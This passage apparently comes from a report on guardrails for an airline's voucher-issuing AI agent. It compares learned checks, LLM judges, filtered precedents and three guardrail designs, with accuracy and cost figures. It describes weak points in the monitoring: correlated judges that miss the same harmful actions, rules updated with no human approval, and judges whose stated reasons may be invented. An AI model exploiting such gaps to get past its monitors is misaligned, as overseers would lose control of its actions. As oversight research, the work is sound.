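Checks learned for one job can also reduce accuracy on another. When Luo and colleagues reused the memory from the website test in a test on hospital records, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to 94%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 100%.

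The published procedure has no step for a person to approve a new or deleted check. AGrail can also overwrite the stored entry for an action when it processes a similar action. Unless the airline logs these changes separately, an investigator may be unable to tell which checks applied to a voucher last month.

### How AgentTrust learns from its judge

AgentTrust, Yang's combination of rules and a language-model judge, learns in two ways. If the judge flags an action with a recognisable dangerous pattern, such as a command that deletes a whole disk, the system turns the pattern into a rule and no longer needs the judge for it. If the danger depends on context, the system stores the verdict as a precedent for the judge to read in similar cases.

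Without context, a harmful action can look exactly like a harmless one. A £50 voucher for a five-hour delay and one for an on-time flight may involve the same function and amount. To test whether more rules would help, Yang wrote an extra set by hand and tried it on 189 actions from a new collection. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but didn't improve in three of the eight categories. The best judge reached 85%. Yang concludes that rules can't settle cases that depend on context. This is convincing for rules that match the text of an action, but the airline's rule can look up the length of the delay.

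The precedents helped only when Yang filtered them. On 98 actions that depended on context, the judge was right 70% of the time without precedents and 72% when it used its own earlier verdicts as precedents. When the system kept only precedents on which two judges agreed, accuracy rose to 84%. This filter rejected 38% of candidates and raised the share of correct precedents from 70% to 97%.

Part of the gain to 84% may be chance, because precedents with verified answers produced only 79%. Both judges were Anthropic models, and Yang's *Evaluate the Stack* found that judges often miss the same harmful actions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

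Yang simulated the whole learning process, using verdicts recorded in advance. Over 30 streams of 1,500 actions, accuracy on the cases that rules couldn't settle rose from 71% to 80%, while overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 85%. The system never blocked a harmless action, but it could delay one by sending it for review. Yang acknowledges that live use could add problems, because the rules and the precedents both learn from the same judge. For example, a mistaken rule could stay in use after the judge that produced it is replaced, because the system stops consulting the judge on cases the rule covers. The airline should therefore retest learned rules whenever it replaces the judge.

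### Who approved a rule that a model wrote?

Automatic updates can save money. If a new fault causes 40 wrong vouchers a day at £50 each, a three-day review of the rule to stop them costs the airline £6,000. A model could write the rule within seconds.

But suppose the new rule also blocks 60 proper vouchers the next day. If a person had approved it, the airline could ask what that person knew and which tests they had seen. For a rule that nobody reviewed, the log can show at most the model's version, the case that prompted the rule and the time of the change. The airline still has to answer to its customers. Within the company, the closest thing to a responsible person is whoever switched on automatic updates and set their limits.

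The airline can get much of the speed of automatic updates and still require human approval. A model's new rule could immediately start sending matching vouchers to staff, but it couldn't reject them. The rule would expire after three days unless a named person approved it. The model could propose deleting or relaxing a check, but a person would have to make the change. Yang suggests human spot-checks for new precedents but hasn't tested them, so nobody knows how many bad updates they would catch. Reviewers may also approve updates without checking them carefully, as people often do with agents' requests.

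### Adding the voucher tool under three designs

Suppose the airline allows one voucher of up to £100 per booking if the delay is at least three hours and the customer has not had a refund.

With use-case-specific guardrails, staff write a check that looks up the delay, any earlier voucher and any refund. They also have to revise the refund rule so that a customer can't take a voucher and then a refund. The "refund owed" flag stops the agent from ending a run before it has paid, so staff also have to make sure that a voucher clears the flag only if the customer agreed to accept one.

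Testing is harder than it was for the refund rule. Stored runs contain no vouchers, so staff have to invent test cases. In shadow mode, the new rule would only log its verdicts, and no older rule would decide on vouchers in the meantime. If the agent issues 1,000 vouchers a week and the rule takes two weeks to prepare, 2,000 vouchers could go out unchecked. Staff could approve each voucher instead, but at two minutes each, that would take about 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job.

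With a unified guard model that reads the policy, staff can add the voucher rule as a few sentences of text. *Persona Guardrail* describes a similar setup where one classifier uses a different list of allowed and blocked intents for each agent. An update could take an afternoon, but staff still have to make sure the model receives the length of the delay, and test the model on voucher calls.

With a shared core and local additions, the identity check and logging already apply to the new tool, and the core can send any payment that has no specific rule to staff. The airline then writes the same voucher rule as in the use-case-specific design. For the first two weeks, staff approve vouchers while the new rule logs its verdicts, and the airline can compare those verdicts with the staff decisions.

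| Design | Work needed | Vouchers unchecked meanwhile | Explaining a later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case-specific rules | A new voucher rule and a revised refund rule, mostly simple checks (evidence) | All if the system allows unlisted tools, none if it blocks them (reasoning) | Easy, because the log names the rule and the facts (reasoning) |
| Unified guard model | New policy text, the delay as an input, and tests (reasoning) | None if every call reaches the model, but it can't apply the voucher rule until staff add it (reasoning) | Hard, because the model's stated reason may be invented (evidence) |
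| Shared core with additions | The same rules, plus a check that they fit the core (reasoning) | None if the core sends unlisted payments to staff (reasoning) | Fairly easy, but the log must name the versions of both parts (reasoning) |

The two entries marked as evidence rely on indirect findings from Hong and colleagues' analysis of an airline policy and OpenAI's warning about its gpt-oss-safeguard models. Neither source measured what happens when a live agent gains a tool, and nobody appears to have timed how long the three designs take to handle the same change.

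For vouchers, the shared core seems the best choice because it lets the airline launch the tool before the tool's rule is ready without leaving payments unchecked. Most of that protection comes from how the core treats unlisted tools. An airline with only use-case-specific rules could get the same protection by sending staff every call to an unlisted tool.
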